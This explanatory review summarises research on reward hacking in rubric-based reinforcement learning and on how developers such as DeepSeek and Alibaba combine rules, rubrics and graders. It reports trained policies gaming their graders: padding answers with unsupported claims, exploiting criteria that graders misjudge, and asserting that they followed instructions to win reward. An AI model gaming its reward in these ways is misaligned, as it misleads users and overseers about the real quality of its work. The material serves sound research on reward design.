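*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) distinguishes two problems that look alike in the reward. The grader may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the criteria may leave out something that matters.

To study the first problem, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models marked the same responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied, according to its grader, and measured the share that all three panel members rejected.

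| Grader in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak grader, the reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. On HealthBench, this policy's score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

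The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They marked a criterion with several parts as met when the response satisfied only some of them, credited claims that the response had implied but not made, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. For example, one criterion in the bicarbonate rubric requires both the calculation and a note of the lower dose. A grader making the first mistake might give the second response all three points for the calculation alone, raising its reward from 0.32 to 0.45. The strong grader made about one-seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, in nearly the same proportions.

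A better grader can't fix the second problem, because even a perfect one only works out the rubric's total without error, and a fault that no criterion covers doesn't lower that total. Suppose an extra sentence has a one in five chance of satisfying another criterion and a one in five chance of being false. If no criterion penalises false statements, adding the sentence can raise the reward but can't lower it. In the bicarbonate example, recommending the risky full dose is penalised no more than recommending no dose.

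Mahmoud and colleagues found this pattern in the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The panel of models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

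The weights given to the criteria may explain this. About 90 per cent of the total weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, and under 9 per cent to criteria about accuracy or things to avoid. During training, the policy met more of the criteria for containing something and slightly fewer of those about accuracy or things to avoid, while its responses grew longer and made more false claims.

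Overall quality, judged without a rubric, still fell less with the strong grader than with the weak one. It fell 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. This fits the distinction, because a strong grader removes most of the loss from misjudged criteria but not the loss from missing ones.

These results come from one training run per combination, and language models also made the judgements that used no rubric. They may undervalue a long answer that a doctor would find useful. The training rubrics also had no negative weights, and HealthBench's physicians gave about 22 per cent of the weight to criteria on accuracy or things to avoid. Better rubrics should therefore help somewhat, although the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues suggests that a language model can't simply write the missing penalties in advance.

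### Adding rules and an overall judgement

One way to deal with incomplete rubrics is to add a score for the response as a whole. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) averages three scores, each between 0 and 1: one from a rubric, one from programs that check explicit limits such as length, and one from a language model's overall rating. The overall rating can penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, but it is also the kind of unguided judgement that rubrics were meant to replace. The researchers gradually reduced its weight during training.

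Four models trained this way gained an average of 4.7 to 8.7 points across tests of writing, chat and instruction following. These gains are relative to the same models before training, so they don't show that the mixture beats a good reward model. There is more direct evidence on grading from RewardBench 2, where the mixture raised one language model's accuracy from 80.0 to 85.1 per cent. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on precise instructions, where programs can help most.

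*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, October 2026) divides a rubric into hard rules, which a response either meets or doesn't, and principles, which the grader scores from 0 to 100. Each hard rule is worth one point, and all the principles together are worth slightly less than one, so a response that meets three rules always beats one that meets two, however well each does on the principles. The grader can also write and run short programs, so it counts words with code instead of estimating.

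They also found that a more accurate grader doesn't always train a better policy. Training with the most accurate rival rubric grader they tested, which compares responses in pairs, produced a policy whose responses included statements that it had followed the instructions. This policy scored lower on IFEval than the model did before training. Measuring a grader's accuracy on stored pairs can't reveal this weakness if none of the stored responses includes such a statement.

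### What developers combine now

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek uses simple rules or tests wherever an answer is easy to check. For everything else, the company writes rubrics and has a generative reward model grade the responses. It no longer trains reward models that output only a number, which it used for helpfulness and safety in DeepSeek-R1. It says the new approach needs far less human annotation.

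DeepSeek uses the network being trained as the generative reward model too, and improves both its answers and its judging with reinforcement learning. This resembles the setup that collapsed in Dash and colleagues' experiment. Training the judge directly may prevent the collapse, as labelled examples did in that experiment. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but gives no figures with the claim.

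DeepSeek also stopped mixing different rewards in one final stage of reinforcement learning. It now trains a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO. It then distills more than ten of these specialists into one final model. During distillation, the final model writes its own responses, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist.

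The merging stage therefore doesn't require putting a checker's reward and a rubric score on the same scale, a problem the developers of Tülu 3 ran into when they added two graders' scores together. Merging also means that DeepSeek doesn't have to choose an order for the training stages. But the final model may copy any bad habit that a specialist learned from its grader.

The last stage of reinforcement learning for Alibaba's Qwen3 in 2025 covered more than 20 kinds of task and used three sources of reward. Rules graded tasks with clear requirements, a large language model compared other responses with reference answers, and a reward model fitted to human preferences scored the rest. Alibaba and DeepSeek both use rules where they can and differ mainly on open-ended requests, where Alibaba relied on learned preferences and DeepSeek now relies on written criteria.

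Other developers appear to have moved in DeepSeek's direction. Weng and colleagues cite recent technical reports, including one from Xiaomi in 2026, as evidence that rubrics, generative graders and programs matter in large-scale training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a project in which combining checkers for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

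The companies with the strongest closed models disclose much less. In its second account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it uses several reward signals and their relative weights shape how a model behaves. It listed correctness, helpfulness, safety and users' approval among the things it considers, but did not publish the weights. Anthropic has explained constitutional AI in detail, but not how much of a current Claude model's training depends on it. Lambert describes the leading companies as relying heavily on language-model graders. His account indicates the direction of the change, but not how any one company divides its training between rules, rubrics and preferences.
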